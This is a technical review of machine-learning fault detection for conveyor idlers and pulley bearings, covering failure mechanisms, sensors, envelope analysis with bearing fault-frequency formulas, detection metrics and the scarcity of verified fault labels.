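# Machine-learning fault detection for conveyors and industrial machinery: scarce fault data, moves between sites and missed faults

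## How conveyors and machines fail, and how a monitoring system listens to them

Machine-learning fault detection systems record a machine's vibration, sound, heat or appearance and use a trained model to find signs that a part has begun to fail. Mines, ports and factories use them on conveyors, pumps, fans and gearboxes. The older approaches are to replace parts on a schedule, send someone to look and listen, or wait for a breakdown. Most of these machines turn on rolling bearings. A rolling bearing has two steel rings with balls or rollers running between them, a cage that keeps them apart, and grease. Much of the work on fault detection involves judging a bearing's condition without taking the machine apart.

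### What a conveyor consists of, and what breaks

A belt conveyor is a loop of reinforced rubber stretched between two large drums, the head pulley and the tail pulley. An electric motor turns the head pulley through couplings and a gearbox, and the pulley drags the belt round. The loop has at least one splice, where two belt ends are joined, on some belts with a metal clip. Between the pulleys the belt rests on free-turning rollers called idlers. These usually sit three to a frame, with the outer two tilted so that the belt forms a trough. *A Brief Review of Acoustic and Vibration Signal-Based Fault Detection* (Alharbi, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes each idler as a shell on a shaft with two bearings and two sealing systems. More idlers underneath support the empty belt on its way back.

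Idlers are simple and cheap, but their number makes them a problem. Carvalho, Nascimento and colleagues (2020), in *A UAV-Based Framework for Semi-Automated Thermographic Inspection of Belt Conveyors*, worked at a port with more than 120 km of conveyor and over 200,000 rollers. Mining3, an Australian mining research organisation, reports in *Conveyor condition monitoring with fibre optic acoustics*, an account of a system it was developing, that even a narrow belt has 2,700 rollers per kilometre and that a mine with 60 km of conveyors may replace up to 40 a day. Jiao, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Designing and optimizing an intelligent self-powered condition monitoring system*, report that idlers typically last one to two years.

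Those last two figures do not fit together. Sixty kilometres of conveyor with 2,700 rollers per kilometre has 162,000 rollers, and if they lasted two years, the mine would have to change more than 220 a day. Changing forty a day implies an average life of about eleven years. Perhaps conditions in a wet coal mine and on a dry overland line differ enough to explain the gap, or perhaps one of the figures is imprecise. On either figure, only a small fraction of the rollers is close to failure on any given day, which matters a great deal for false alarms.

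Mining3 ranks conveyor faults by how often they occur: blocked chutes first, then failed carrying rollers, failed return rollers, splice failures, belt rips, and broken drive machinery. Excluding chutes, rollers are the most common source of faults. *Full-Line Idler Fault Monitoring in Belt Conveyors via UWFBG-DAS* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 51% of conveyor mechanical failures to idlers, the rollers that support the belt. A collapsed roller need not stop the belt, and a fitter can replace one in a few minutes. But when a roller seizes, the belt scrapes over it, which wears the rubber and can start a fire.

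*Detection and Analysis of Conveyor Belt Damage* (Rzeszowska, Błażej and Jurdziak, 2026) sorts belt faults by mechanism. Ordinary wear thins the rubber cover. In misalignment, or mistracking, the belt drifts sideways until its edge rubs on the structure and material spills. A longitudinal tear starts when a sharp rock or a trapped piece of metal slits the belt. The cut lengthens as the belt keeps moving, so even a few minutes' delay matters. Splices and steel cords weaken from the inside under repeated loading, often without visible damage on the surface.

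### One bearing, from first crack to seizure

For *Failure analysis of idler roller bearings in belt conveyors*, Vasic, Stojanovic and Blagojevic (2020) collected a hundred idler bearings over six months of servicing and classified the damage in each. The most common type, at 42.3%, was plastic deformation, in which metal is permanently pushed out of shape. *Advanced Image Analytics for Mobile Robot-Based Condition Monitoring in Hazardous Environments* describes the usual sequence, in which uneven load or poor assembly squeezes the grease out from between the surfaces, metal runs on metal, and the bearing overheats. Dust and moisture also shorten a bearing's life.

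When one such bearing begins to crack, the microscopic cracks send out very weak elastic waves at very high frequencies, even above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. *Highly Reliable Multicomponent MEMS Sensor for Predictive Maintenance Management of Rolling Bearings*, a paper on a miniature vibration sensor, describes these waves as the earliest in a sequence of signs. As the damage grows, a pit opens, and every ball that rolls over it causes a small knock. Each knock makes the bearing's parts vibrate at their natural frequencies, typically between 2 and 6 kHz.

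The knocks come at a regular rate, the fault frequency, which depends on the bearing's geometry and speed. Idlers turn slowly, so the rate is low. *Local damage detection in rolling element bearings* (2025) works with a common idler bearing turning at 105 to 110 revolutions a minute, with a probable fault frequency of 5.5 Hz, or about three knocks per turn. An ordinary frequency spectrum tends to show the ringing and hide the rate of the knocks. Envelope analysis finds that rate by tracing the outline of the ringing and measuring how often it rises.

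In the last stage, the gaps inside the bearing widen, overall vibration climbs, and the distinct fault frequencies disappear into broad noise. High-frequency readings may fall at this point because the edges of the pits round off and loose metal fills some of the holes, according to CBM Connect's *10 Minute Talk*, a training text for maintenance staff. A simple alarm rule that waits for high-frequency energy to rise could therefore register an improvement shortly before the bearing collapses. Monitoring overall vibration doesn't solve this problem, since it often rises only in the final stages, as the instrument maker Brüel & Kjær warns.

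Once an idler roller seizes, its bearing no longer makes a fault sound to record, as Siami, Dąbek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Heterogeneous Information Fusion for Robot-Based Automated Monitoring of Bearings in Harsh Environments*. The remaining signs are heat from the belt rubbing on the roller and the visible fact that the roller isn't turning.

Maintenance engineers draw this history as a curve running from P, the first detectable sign of a fault, to F, the failure of the part. The time between them is the P-F interval, and inspections only help if the gap between them is shorter than that. In the curve for idlers that Nam, Shim and colleagues (2025) give in *MIRA*, vibration and sound appear well before heat, and visible signs such as a stuck roller appear late. P therefore depends on the sensor, and an ultrasonic probe gives a longer warning of a bearing failure than a camera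 does.

It is much less clear how many days this takes. Nam and colleagues present their curve as theory. Achouch, Dhouib and colleagues (2026) reviewed 131 studies of conveyor fault detection in *From Detection to Prediction* and found that researchers rarely report the run-to-failure or replacement records that would settle the question. Researchers also differ on how early heat appears. Carvalho and colleagues count a bearing 5 °C warmer than its neighbours as an early-stage malfunction, whereas Siami and colleagues saw temperature change when the idler was already close to failure.

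### The sensors and their blind spots

An accelerometer measures vibration by direct contact, usually from the conveyor frame. Alharbi and colleagues found it the most common source of data, because the signal is easy to read. Roos and Heyns, in *In-belt vibration monitoring of conveyor belt idler bearings*, cite between 7,400 and 16,392 bearings per kilometre and consider a sensor on each prohibitively expensive. Manufacturers also sell "smart idlers" with the sensor inside, but the owner of an existing line would have to replace every roller to get full coverage. Jiao and colleagues offer a detachable unit powered by the roller's rotation, which solves the battery problem, but full coverage would still require a very large number of units.

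Roos and Heyns mounted a single accelerometer on the belt, so that it passed over every idler in turn. The data logger cost about as much as a metre of steel-reinforced belt. When they shook a piece of real belt on a test bench, however, the rubber blocked most vibration above about 200 Hz. A sensor on the belt can therefore detect only the later stages of damage, and they designed the logger for those.

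Microphones are cheap, need no contact and cover several idlers at once, but they also pick up other noise. For *A method for signal components identification in acoustic signal* (2025), researchers used an ordinary smartphone to record each idler on a working conveyor for ten seconds. Whenever the metal clip in the belt struck a roller, it made a sharp but harmless bang across all frequencies, which can hide a real bearing fault. Two such bangs in one fragment of a recording were enough to defeat methods that analyse only frequency.

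A thermal camera can detect frictional heat from a distance, on many rollers in one frame, but its readings can mislead. Carvalho and colleagues photographed the same roller twice within two minutes and measured a maximum of 63.3 °C from 3 m away and 47.9 °C from 11 m, because each pixel at 11 m averages an area that 22 pixels cover up close. Reflections can make a healthy roller look hot. When the belt runs empty, a bad bearing carries so little load that it can look normal, and an inspector on the ground sometimes cannot tell whether the belt is loaded. Alharbi and colleagues also list dust as a problem, and they left thermal methods out of their review as not reliable enough.

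These sensors provide little information about the inside of the belt. Rzeszowska and colleagues describe four kinds of scanner that inspect the belt itself. Cameras, often with a laser line across the belt, find cuts and tears on the surface, but dust and changing light interfere with them. Magnetic scanners find broken steel cords by the disturbance the breaks cause in a magnetic field. They work only on steel-cord belts, and their readings shift with the gap between sensor and belt. Ultrasonic sensors measure the belt's thickness, which shows how worn it is. X-ray machines show the cords directly, but they are expensive and subject to radiation rules. An indirect method, which needs no sensors along the belt, is to measure the current that the drive motor draws. A mistracking or slipping belt changes this current, but so do load, speed and a worn gearbox.

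Distributed acoustic sensing uses a fibre-optic cable as something like a row of microphones. A unit at one end fires short laser pulses down a glass fibre fixed to the conveyor frame. Imperfections in the glass scatter a little light back, vibration alters that light, and the time it takes to return shows where along the cable the vibration happened. Mining3 splits the line into 750 mm sections, so a 20 km conveyor produces about 27,000 plots. It reports that the fibre can register single raindrops, which made the noise of loose bolts and nearby machinery hard to remove. At the time of writing, its system could not detect blocked chutes, splice failures or belt rips.

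Liu and colleagues tested a variant with weak reflectors built into the fibre every 3 m, on about 1.2 km of conveyor at a coal-fired power station. They replaced ten idlers at known positions with faulty ones and saw a clear rise in vibration energy at nine. Their system took 1,000 samples a second, which limits it to frequencies below 500 Hz, so it cannot directly detect the kilohertz ringing of a newly formed pit and relies on the frame's vibration instead. Each 3 m zone also holds several rollers, so someone still has to go and find the faulty one.

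Suppliers make larger claims. The Australian science agency CSIRO (2019) reported claims by Mining3 and its commercial partner that their product, Aura IQ, can detect a broken ball or a cracked cage and predict seizure, and that four trials had been "highly successful". In *AI monitoring enables early fault detection* (Davies, 2026), the technology company Huawei claims that one fibre can monitor tens of kilometres in real time, with fewer false alarms and a "signal sampling rate" of 99.9%. That rate describes how faithfully the equipment captures the signal, not the share of failing bearings it finds, which neither article gives.

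Robots and drones can carry the same microphones and cameras. Carvalho and colleagues calculated that a drone could cover both sides of a 1.5 km conveyor in 5.5 minutes, while an inspector spending two seconds on each roller would need 5.6 hours. Local law required a human pilot for the drone. Drones fly poorly indoors, and ground robots struggle with ladders and unpaved paths. Both leave gaps between visits, and a fault whose P-F interval is shorter than the gap can lead to failure before the next visit.

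### From signal to work order

Signals from all these sensors go through much the same processing steps. Nam and colleagues' test conveyor, which was 7 m long and had ten sensor units, is a complete example. Each unit held one microphone and two accelerometers. Software first filtered out everything below 300 Hz to remove wind, rain and motor rumble. It then cut the recording into two-second windows and turned each into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A neural network trained only on healthy running reconstructed each spectrogram, and the size of its error became the anomaly score, a measure of how unusual the signal is.

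Older systems put hand-chosen measurements, or features, in place of the network. Liu and colleagues used one: the energy E in a single frequency band over the past hour, set against the normal value B for the same stretch of conveyor. The score is

R = (E − B) / B

so R = 0.5 means 50% more energy than usual.

A monitoring system raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. Liu and colleagues argue against using one threshold for a whole conveyor, because it would cause false alarms where the background is loud and missed faults where the structure transmits little vibration. They set each zone's threshold at the level below which 95% of its healthy readings fall, so about one healthy reading in twenty still exceeds it. Their site had 420 zones, so a healthy conveyor would trigger around 21 false alarms at each hourly check unless the operator added a further rule, such as waiting for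 several high readings in a row.

A correctly detected fault can still get lost in the paperwork that follows the alarm. Carvalho and colleagues explain that at the port, an inspector's finding becomes a notification in the maintenance software, a planning team schedules the job, and another crew goes out to replace the roller. If the recorded position is wrong, that crew wastes time rechecking the neighbouring rollers or cancels the order. The planner must also decide how urgent the job is. Reliabilityweb, a trade site for maintenance engineers, gives the example of a machine that can't be replaced for another 6 to 12 months, by which time the fault may have advanced a stage.

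### Hits, misses and false alarms

Detection means establishing that something is wrong, while diagnosis means working out what the fault is, where it is and how bad it is. Most of the conveyor literature is about detection, and Achouch and colleagues found that only three of the 131 studies they reviewed estimated a part's remaining life.

To judge a detector one needs to count four outcomes. The table gives invented but plausible numbers for one check of 10,000 idlers.

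| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty idlers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy idlers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The detection rate is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of real faults that raise no alarm, 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of checks on healthy parts that raise an alarm, 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Prevalence is the share of monitored parts that are faulty at the time, 1%.

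Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, about 15%. If fault prevalence drops to 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the same detector's alarms are real. A crew that goes out fifty times for every bad roller will stop going out, and the nominal 90% detection rate will then be of little use.

Many papers instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random faulty sample above a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 10 faulty and 90 healthy recordings there are 900 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 means that the faulty recording scores higher in 855 of them, counting a tie as half. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is useful for comparing models, but it does not give the miss rate at the threshold a mine uses. It also does not depend on how common faults are, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and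 still overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

### Why examples of faults are scarce

A model needs examples of faults to learn to recognise them, but even a conveyor with tens of thousands of bearings supplies few. Idlers run healthy most of the time, and maintenance crews deliberately remove them before they fail. Paul Wilson of Mining3 told CSIRO that operators either replaced bearings too early or let them collapse. Early replacement ends the record before a fault fully develops, and a collapse on an unmonitored conveyor leaves no record.

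Few people look inside a part after it has been replaced. A fitter who has changed a cheap roller in a few minutes has no reason to cut open the old one, so the hundred bearings that Vasic and colleagues examined are valuable. Without an inspection, nobody knows whether the alarm was right or what kind of damage produced the signal. Achouch and colleagues judged that only 35 of the 131 studies they reviewed fully demonstrated a reliable ground truth, meaning independent confirmation of which parts were faulty.

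Studies usually treat an analyst's judgement as the truth. When Mining3 validated its software, the project team examined the flagged spots by hand, using frequency plots from the same fibre. That is a sensible check on the software, but it cannot reveal a fault that left no trace in the fibre signal. The check in the drone study was even less independent. Carvalho and colleagues had no inspector's verdict on each roller, so they defined a defect as a patch above a set temperature and size, and their algorithm looked for patches that met the same definition. It found 100% of them, which measures how well the algorithm applies the definition. They say that expert annotation would have to come after deployment.

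Researchers therefore work with very little fault data or make their own. Among the data sets that Alharbi and colleagues list, one has ten recordings of healthy idlers and ten of defective ones, and another has 420 seconds of sound. Nam and colleagues put dirt into bearings, jammed a stone against a roller, and removed seals and entire rollers, at 14 positions and six belt speeds, which gave them 112 hours of faulty running. But a missing roller or a jammed stone is a sudden, complete fault, so researchers can learn little from it about a bearing in the months when a warning would be most useful.

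Engineers broadly agree that fault examples are lacking but disagree about what should replace them. Some would draw on physics and the reports of experienced vibration analysts, since engineers can calculate a bearing's fault frequency from its geometry before anyone has recorded a failure. Others would train a model only on data from the healthy machine and treat any marked departure from normal as suspect. A third group would use fault data from laboratory rigs, machines at other sites or simulations, and adapt the model to the conveyor in question.

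## The case for physics and expert diagnosis

Vibration analysts were finding failing bearings long before neural networks were trained to do it, and some engineers argue that fault-detection models should build on that knowledge. A damaged bearing knocks at a rate that engineers can calculate from its dimensions and speed. A model given this rate doesn't have to learn it from thousands of recordings of broken machines. It only has to learn how strong the knocking gets before someone should act, and a modest number of faults may be enough for that. Models can also learn from analysts' years of written reports on which machines looked bad and why.

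In *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back*, a review of machine learning for maintenance, Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025) recommend building known physics into the training data, the training objective or the network itself. They do so because a network trained on very little data can fit that data and still give physically impossible answers elsewhere. Adding the physics takes an elaborate simulation for some machines, but only four short formulas for a bearing.

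### Calculating the rate of the knocks

Konstantin-Hansen's *Envelope Analysis for Diagnostics of Local Faults in Rolling Element Bearings*, a guide for users of Brüel & Kjær's instruments, gives the formulas for a pit in the outer ring, the inner ring and a ball. Let n be the number of balls, f the speed of one ring relative to the other in turns per second, and r the ball diameter divided by the pitch diameter (the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres). The contact angle β describes how far the balls press sideways on the rings, and is zero for a plain ball bearing under a straight load.

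Outer ring: f_o = (n/2) × f × (1 − r cos β)

Inner ring: f_i = (n/2) × f × (1 + r cos β)

Ball: f_b = (f/r) × (1 − r² cos² β)

When the inner ring turns, the balls and their cage go round at a little under half its speed. Each ball crosses a pit in the outer ring once per turn of the cage, so n balls make n knocks, and the cage frequency is f_o / n, where f_o is the outer-ring fault frequency. A pit in the inner ring gives more knocks because the inner ring moves past the balls faster than the outer ring does. A damaged ball strikes both rings each time it spins. In an idler, the shaft and inner ring stand still and the outer ring turns with the shell. The three fault frequencies depend only on the relative speed of the rings, so they stay the same. The cage, however, now goes round at a little over half the roller's speed, and its frequency is f_i / n, where f_i is the inner-ring fault frequency.

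The 6204 bearing, a common type in idlers, has 8 balls and a ratio r of about 0.24. With β at zero, f_o is 4 × 0.76 × f, or 3.04 knocks per turn. An idler turning at 105 revolutions a minute makes 1.75 turns a second, which gives 5.3 knocks a second. At 110 revolutions a minute, it gives 5.6 knocks a second. The table shows all four frequencies for this idler at 108 revolutions a minute.

| Damaged part | Knocks per turn | Frequency at 108 rpm |
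|---|---|---|
| Outer ring | 3.04 | 5.5 Hz |
| Inner ring | 4.96 | 8.9 Hz |
| Ball | 3.93 | 7.1 Hz |
| Cage | 0.62 | 1.1 Hz |

The formulas assume that the balls roll without slipping, so measured rates can differ slightly from the calculated ones. They also leave out side peaks that are useful for diagnosis. A pit in the rotating ring passes through the heavily loaded side of the bearing once per revolution, so its knocks grow and fade at that rate. This adds peaks on either side of the fault frequency, spaced by the turning speed. An idler's outer ring rotates, so an analyst should expect these side peaks from outer-ring damage.

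### Envelope analysis, step by step

Knowing the rate is of little use without a way to measure it, and an ordinary frequency spectrum tends to hide it. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) tested this on laboratory bearings from Case Western Reserve University. The researchers gave a classifier only three numbers per recording, the energy at the calculated outer-ring, inner-ring and ball frequencies. With energies from the ordinary spectrum, accuracy was 67.76%, and the healthy bearing had the most energy at the supposed fault frequencies. With energies from the envelope spectrum, accuracy rose to 97.47%. The data set contains only one healthy bearing configuration, so 97.47% is a poor guide to performance in a mine, but the gap between the two results shows how much accuracy depends on which spectrum is used.

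Konstantin-Hansen explains envelope analysis with an artificial signal that contains 40 knocks a second. The knocks rise and fall in strength four times a second, and much stronger random noise below 1 kHz hides them in the raw trace.

1. A band-pass filter discards everything outside a chosen range of frequencies. Konstantin-Hansen kept a band 400 Hz wide around 11.6 kHz, well above the noise. Each knock is so short that it spreads energy over a very wide range, so some of it is still there.
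2. The software traces the outline, or envelope, of what remains, often with an operation called the Hilbert transform. The fast oscillation at 11.6 kHz drops out and leaves a row of pulses 25 milliseconds apart.
3. A frequency spectrum of that outline has peaks at 40 Hz and its multiples, each with smaller peaks 4 Hz to either side.

The analyst then compares the peaks with the calculated frequencies. In one case, a ship's propeller shaft was turning at 177 revolutions a minute, not much faster than an idler, and making a new knocking noise. Nobody knew what type of bearing the shaft had, but there was a record of an earlier fault at 34 to 35 Hz. The envelope spectrum had peaks at 35.19 Hz and its multiples, with side peaks 2.95 Hz away, which is the shaft's rotation frequency. The analyst diagnosed inner-ring damage. The crew replaced the bearing, and an inspection then confirmed the diagnosis.

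Someone has to choose the band for the first step, and the result depends heavily on that choice. A band around one of the structure's natural frequencies is a good choice, since the knocks excite them. Konstantin-Hansen suggests finding these frequencies by stopping the machine and hitting it with a hammer. *Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery Using Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* describes a simpler rule for a laboratory rig that turned at up to 60 revolutions a second. Imbalance and misalignment produce peaks up to about four times that speed, or 240 Hz, so the band ran from 300 to 2,000 Hz.

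Envelope analysis is also better for identifying a fault than for assessing its severity. The height of a peak depends on where the sensor is mounted and how the structure transmits vibration, and Konstantin-Hansen warns that these factors may affect it more than the condition of the bearing does. An analyst can follow the trend at one fixed sensor, but can't tell how severe the damage is from a single measurement.

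Identifying a fault requires a recording long enough to separate similar frequencies. Konstantin-Hansen mounted a worn-out bearing in a lathe and found a peak near the calculated outer-ring frequency of 80.81 Hz. A finer analysis put the peak at 79.78 Hz, two and a half times the shaft speed, which indicates a loose bearing rather than a pit. The guide recommends a frequency resolution five to ten times finer than the gap between the candidate frequencies, and the recording must last longer than one divided by that resolution.

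This rule is very hard to apply to a 6204 idler bearing. Outer-ring damage gives 3.04 knocks per turn, and a loose bearing can produce a peak at exactly 3 times the turning speed. At 108 revolutions a minute, those are 5.47 and 5.40 Hz. Separating them by the rule would take a recording of one to two minutes with the belt speed steady to well under 1%, but this idler drifted between 105 and 110 revolutions a minute. A ten-second recording can show that something in the roller is knocking about three times per turn, but the frequency of that peak alone can't identify the cause. This may not matter for a cheap roller, since a fitter would replace it either way, but it matters more if someone wants to use the diagnosis as a training label.

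### The metal clip

The idler sound recordings described earlier are a good test of the method on a working conveyor. *A method for signal components identification in acoustic signal* cut one recording of a faulty idler into two-second fragments of increasing difficulty. In the first, the knocks stood out clearly. In the second, background noise hid two of them. The third contained two bangs from the metal clip in the belt.

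They compared three ways of choosing the frequency band automatically. The best known is spectral kurtosis, which scores each band by how spiky its signal is, because knocks are spiky. On the first two fragments, spectral kurtosis and one other method led to the correct fault frequency of 5.47 Hz, while the third method failed. On the third fragment all three failed, because clip bangs are spiky too. One method still picked the right band, but that band also contained the bangs.

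The researchers' own solution separates the signal by time instead of by frequency. They divide the recording into very short slices, each with its own spectrum, and use a clustering algorithm to group slices with similar spectra. The clip bangs resemble nothing else, so the algorithm excludes them as outliers. A second round of clustering separates the slices with knocks from those with background noise, and envelope analysis of the knocks alone gives 5.47 Hz, even in the third fragment.

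They also ran simulations to find the limits of this approach, with 100 artificial signals for each combination of noise level and bang rate. Raising the bang rate from one to seven made little difference, but steady noise did much more harm. The method found the right frequency in nearly every run when the knocks were at least as strong as the noise. It succeeded less often when the noise was stronger, and at the highest noise level it did no better than the unprocessed signal. So the method can deal with clips, but it would still fail on a loud conveyor.

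Other papers report similar results. *Local damage detection in rolling element bearings* covers an idler and a drive pulley bearing with a fault at 12.6 Hz. In both cases, the envelope spectrum revealed the fault only after the researchers had processed the signal further. *A crayfish-optimized wavelet filter and its application to fault diagnosis* (2025) tunes a filter with a search algorithm modelled on crayfish, and also recovers a 12.6 Hz outer-ring fault from a conveyor's drive station.

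There is less independent evidence here than the number of papers suggests. The 12.6 Hz fault may well come from the same bearing in both papers. *Bearing damage detection with orthogonal and non-negative low-rank feature extraction* (2024) uses a smartphone recording of an idler with clip noise between about the ninth and tenth second, and *Local damage detection in rolling element bearings* describes its recording in almost the same words. The researchers also knew that there was a fault to find, and tuning a filter until a known fault appears is much easier than deciding whether an unknown roller has one. Some of the measures of success are also doubtful. Kurtosis in the idler recording rose about 26-fold after processing, which the researchers took as a first sign of damage, but a clip bang would also raise it.

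### Pulley bearings on 61 conveyors

These studies each cover only a few signals. Testing whether the approach works at scale requires many bearings and a model that detects faults without human judgment. In *Bearing Fault Detection in Conveyor Belt Drums Using Machine Learning*, Bauler, Cordioli and colleagues (2024) tested such a model on the pulley bearings of 61 conveyors in the mining industry. They worked with Dynamox, which makes wireless vibration sensors.

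The sensors, glued or screwed to the bearing housings at 550 measurement points, recorded vibration daily over two years. About every two weeks, one of the company's analysts reported on the condition of each point. The researchers discarded recordings of stopped machines, recordings that overloaded the sensor, and entries with missing or contradictory details. They paired each report with the recording closest to it in time, which left 7,002 pairs. The analysts found bearing wear in 2,047 of these, no failure in 4,466, and some other problem, mostly a loss of stiffness, in 489. The researchers counted everything except bearing wear as negative.

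From each recording they calculated the kind of features an analyst would look at. Some were general, such as the overall vibration level and kurtosis. Others came from the envelope spectrum, at up to five multiples of the outer-ring, inner-ring and ball frequencies. They trained four standard models on these features. The simplest, logistic regression, converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

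Neighbouring sensors pick up much of the same vibration, so a model might recognise the conveyor rather than the fault. To prevent this, the researchers grouped neighbouring points and set aside a random 20% of the groups for the final test. They used the same groups to cross-validate on the remaining data, with each part serving in turn as the test set.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, test | False-alarm rate at 90% detection |
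|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.93 | 23% |
| Support vector machine | 0.84 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.94 | 19% |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.93 | 29% |

The random forest performed best, with a test AUROC of 0.94, which is a strong result for real machines in a harsh environment. Logistic regression scored only 0.01 lower. That supports the physics camp's claim, because when a weighted sum of the features does nearly as well as a forest of decision trees, most of the knowledge must be in the features.

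The cross-validation scores are less encouraging. Models usually do about as well in the final test as in cross-validation, or slightly worse, but here all four did better, three of them by 0.08 or more. The researchers retrained the models on all the training data before the test, which may have helped a little, but more likely the randomly chosen test groups were easier than average. In that case, a new group of conveyors would probably give a score nearer 0.83.

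The difference is large in practice. If the scores of healthy and faulty bearings follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 implies a false-alarm rate of 18% at a detection rate of 90%, close to the 19% that Bauler and colleagues measured. An AUROC of 0.83 implies 47%. The method is rough (for the support vector machine it predicts 35% against a measured 50%), but it suggests that 19% is close to a best case.

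The 7,002 samples come from fewer than 7,002 bearings, with about 13 samples per measurement point. A worn bearing could appear in several reports before it was replaced, which may partly explain why 29% of the samples were faulty. A maintenance crew would find a far lower share of faults on its rounds, so a smaller share of alarms would turn out to be real in daily use.

A deeper problem is that the labels are analysts' opinions, and the paper describes no check against opened bearings. If an analyst overlooked a fault, the data set lists that bearing as healthy, and a model trained on it learns to overlook similar faults. If a model did find the fault, the evaluation would count it as a false alarm. The 90% detection rate is therefore the share of analyst-reported faults that the model also found. As in Mining3's check of its fibre system, the analysts and the model also worked from the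 same kind of signal.

The sensors also limited the study. They took 2,048 samples a second for four seconds, and a sensor can't capture frequencies above half its sampling rate, here 1,024 Hz. A new pit typically makes a bearing ring at 2 to 6 kHz, so the recordings missed that ringing. Most of the features the random forest relied on came from the envelope, but the two most important were overall vibration levels, and the most useful frequency range was 5 to 200 Hz. The researchers suggest that this reflects advanced damage, with fault frequencies already visible in the ordinary spectrum. The study therefore shows that a model can find late-stage wear in pulley bearings, but it provides little evidence of how early a model could give a warning.

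### Field evidence since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated this test on a comparable number of conveyors, although idlers, rollers and their bearings were the subject of 50 of the 131 conveyor studies reviewed by Achouch and colleagues (2026), more than any other component. Some of the researchers who ran the test later used public laboratory data in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025), where a random forest with hand-made features beat deep networks on one data set and lost to them on others.

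The 2026 field test by Liu and colleagues used physics at an earlier stage, to decide where to put the sensors. They built a simplified computer model of the conveyor's frame, found that the middle crossbeam carried idler vibration well, and fixed their optical fibre there. This required no fault recordings. But their test of ten deliberately installed faulty idlers didn't use a model trained on analysts' reports, so it isn't evidence for or against the pulley result.

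The most informative update comes from outside mining. For *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues interviewed analysts at two large process industries in northern Sweden and at an international supplier of monitoring systems. The alarm systems there already work as the physics camp recommends. Software calculates features at the bearings' fault frequencies and raises an alarm when one passes a threshold set by an analyst for that component. The paper reports that these systems catch most faults, but that fewer than 20% of their alarms are informative. The claim that they catch most faults rests on the experience of the people involved, not on a count of missed faults.

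Faulty cables and sensors are a particular source of false alarms. Better bearing formulas won't fix this, because they only describe how a damaged ring behaves. An experienced analyst recognises a bad cable because they have seen one before. Löwenmark and colleagues therefore want to use the notes and work orders that analysts have attached to old signals as a substitute for labels. In their system, a language model searches this archive for similar past cases and helps to sort new alarms. Their results are preliminary and come from an evaluation with one experienced analyst. Like the pulley labels, the archive contains only what somebody noticed.

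### Unknown speeds and slow rollers

Critics of hand-made features object that the formulas need inputs a mine may not have. Vieira and colleagues list the dependence on speed and bearing geometry as a notable limitation, whereas a deep network can work from the raw signal. In the pulley study, Dynamox's customers entered an estimated speed and the type of bearing. If the speed estimate were 5% too high, software looking for the fifth multiple of a 12.6 Hz fault frequency would look about 3 Hz above the real peak. Records of bearing types may be even worse for thousands of idlers that have been replaced over the years with whatever was in stock.

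One can often measure the speed instead. Konstantin-Hansen reads it from the low end of the vibration spectrum, and *Sound Analysis for Speed Estimation of Induction Motors Under Non-Stationary Conditions* (2026) describes how to estimate a motor's speed from its sound alone, even while the speed is changing. An idler has no motor, but the belt turns it, so its rotation rate is the belt speed divided by the roller's circumference. Speed that drifts during a recording is harder to deal with, because a long recording blurs the peak and a short one can't locate it precisely. *Identification of fault frequency variation in the envelope spectrum* (2024) offers a statistical test for whether the estimated fault frequency is constant. If it isn't, the procedure helps determine whether the machine changed speed or the estimates were bad.

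Slow rotation is a more serious objection, and it is common in conveyors. According to *Low-Speed Fault Diagnosis of Machinery Based on Improved Spectral Amplitude Modulation*, envelope analysis becomes much less reliable at low speed because weak knocks disappear in the noise, and choosing the frequency band still depends on expert knowledge. The paper proposes a modified spectrum that strengthens faint signatures. Laboratory tests can easily miss this problem. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bearing fault diagnosis based on multi-scale spectral images and convolutional neural network*, tested 6204 bearings in a real conveyor idler but ran it at 1,080 revolutions a minute, about ten times the speed of the idler in the smartphone recordings. At that speed, a pit in the outer ring produces 109 knocks in two seconds instead of 11, and each ball strikes it much harder.

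Early damage is hard to detect for a similar reason. *Fault Diagnosis and Classification of Rolling Bearings Using ICEEMDAN–CNN–BiLSTM and Acoustic Emission* argues for measuring the elastic waves from the first cracks, because vibration signals are weak at this stage and overlap with background noise. But recording waves above 20 kHz requires more than 40,000 samples a second, about twenty times the rate in the pulley study. A mine could afford such sensors on a drive pulley but hardly on every idler.

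### Physics inside newer models

Much recent work combines physics with machine learning. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a large model that is meant for many kinds of machine but still takes as inputs the bearing's number of balls, diameters and contact angle, along with the four fault frequencies calculated from them. *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (2025) includes measurements of the envelope spectrum at the outer-ring and inner-ring fault frequencies in the loss function, the error that training tries to reduce.

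A third use of the formulas is to check a network's answer. In an example from *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026), a network estimated a fault frequency of 74.63 Hz for a laboratory bearing with outer-ring damage. The calculated value was 76.32 Hz, and the system's report cited the 1.69 Hz difference as support for the diagnosis.

The diagnosis was right, but the check is weaker than it looks. For an eight-ball bearing of this type, a calculated fault frequency of 76.32 Hz implies a shaft turning about 25 times a second. Three times that speed is 75 Hz, which is closer to the network's estimate than 76.32 Hz is. As with the 6204 idler bearing, the two frequencies are so close that a tolerance of 1.69 Hz can't distinguish a pit in the outer ring from an ordinary multiple of the shaft speed.

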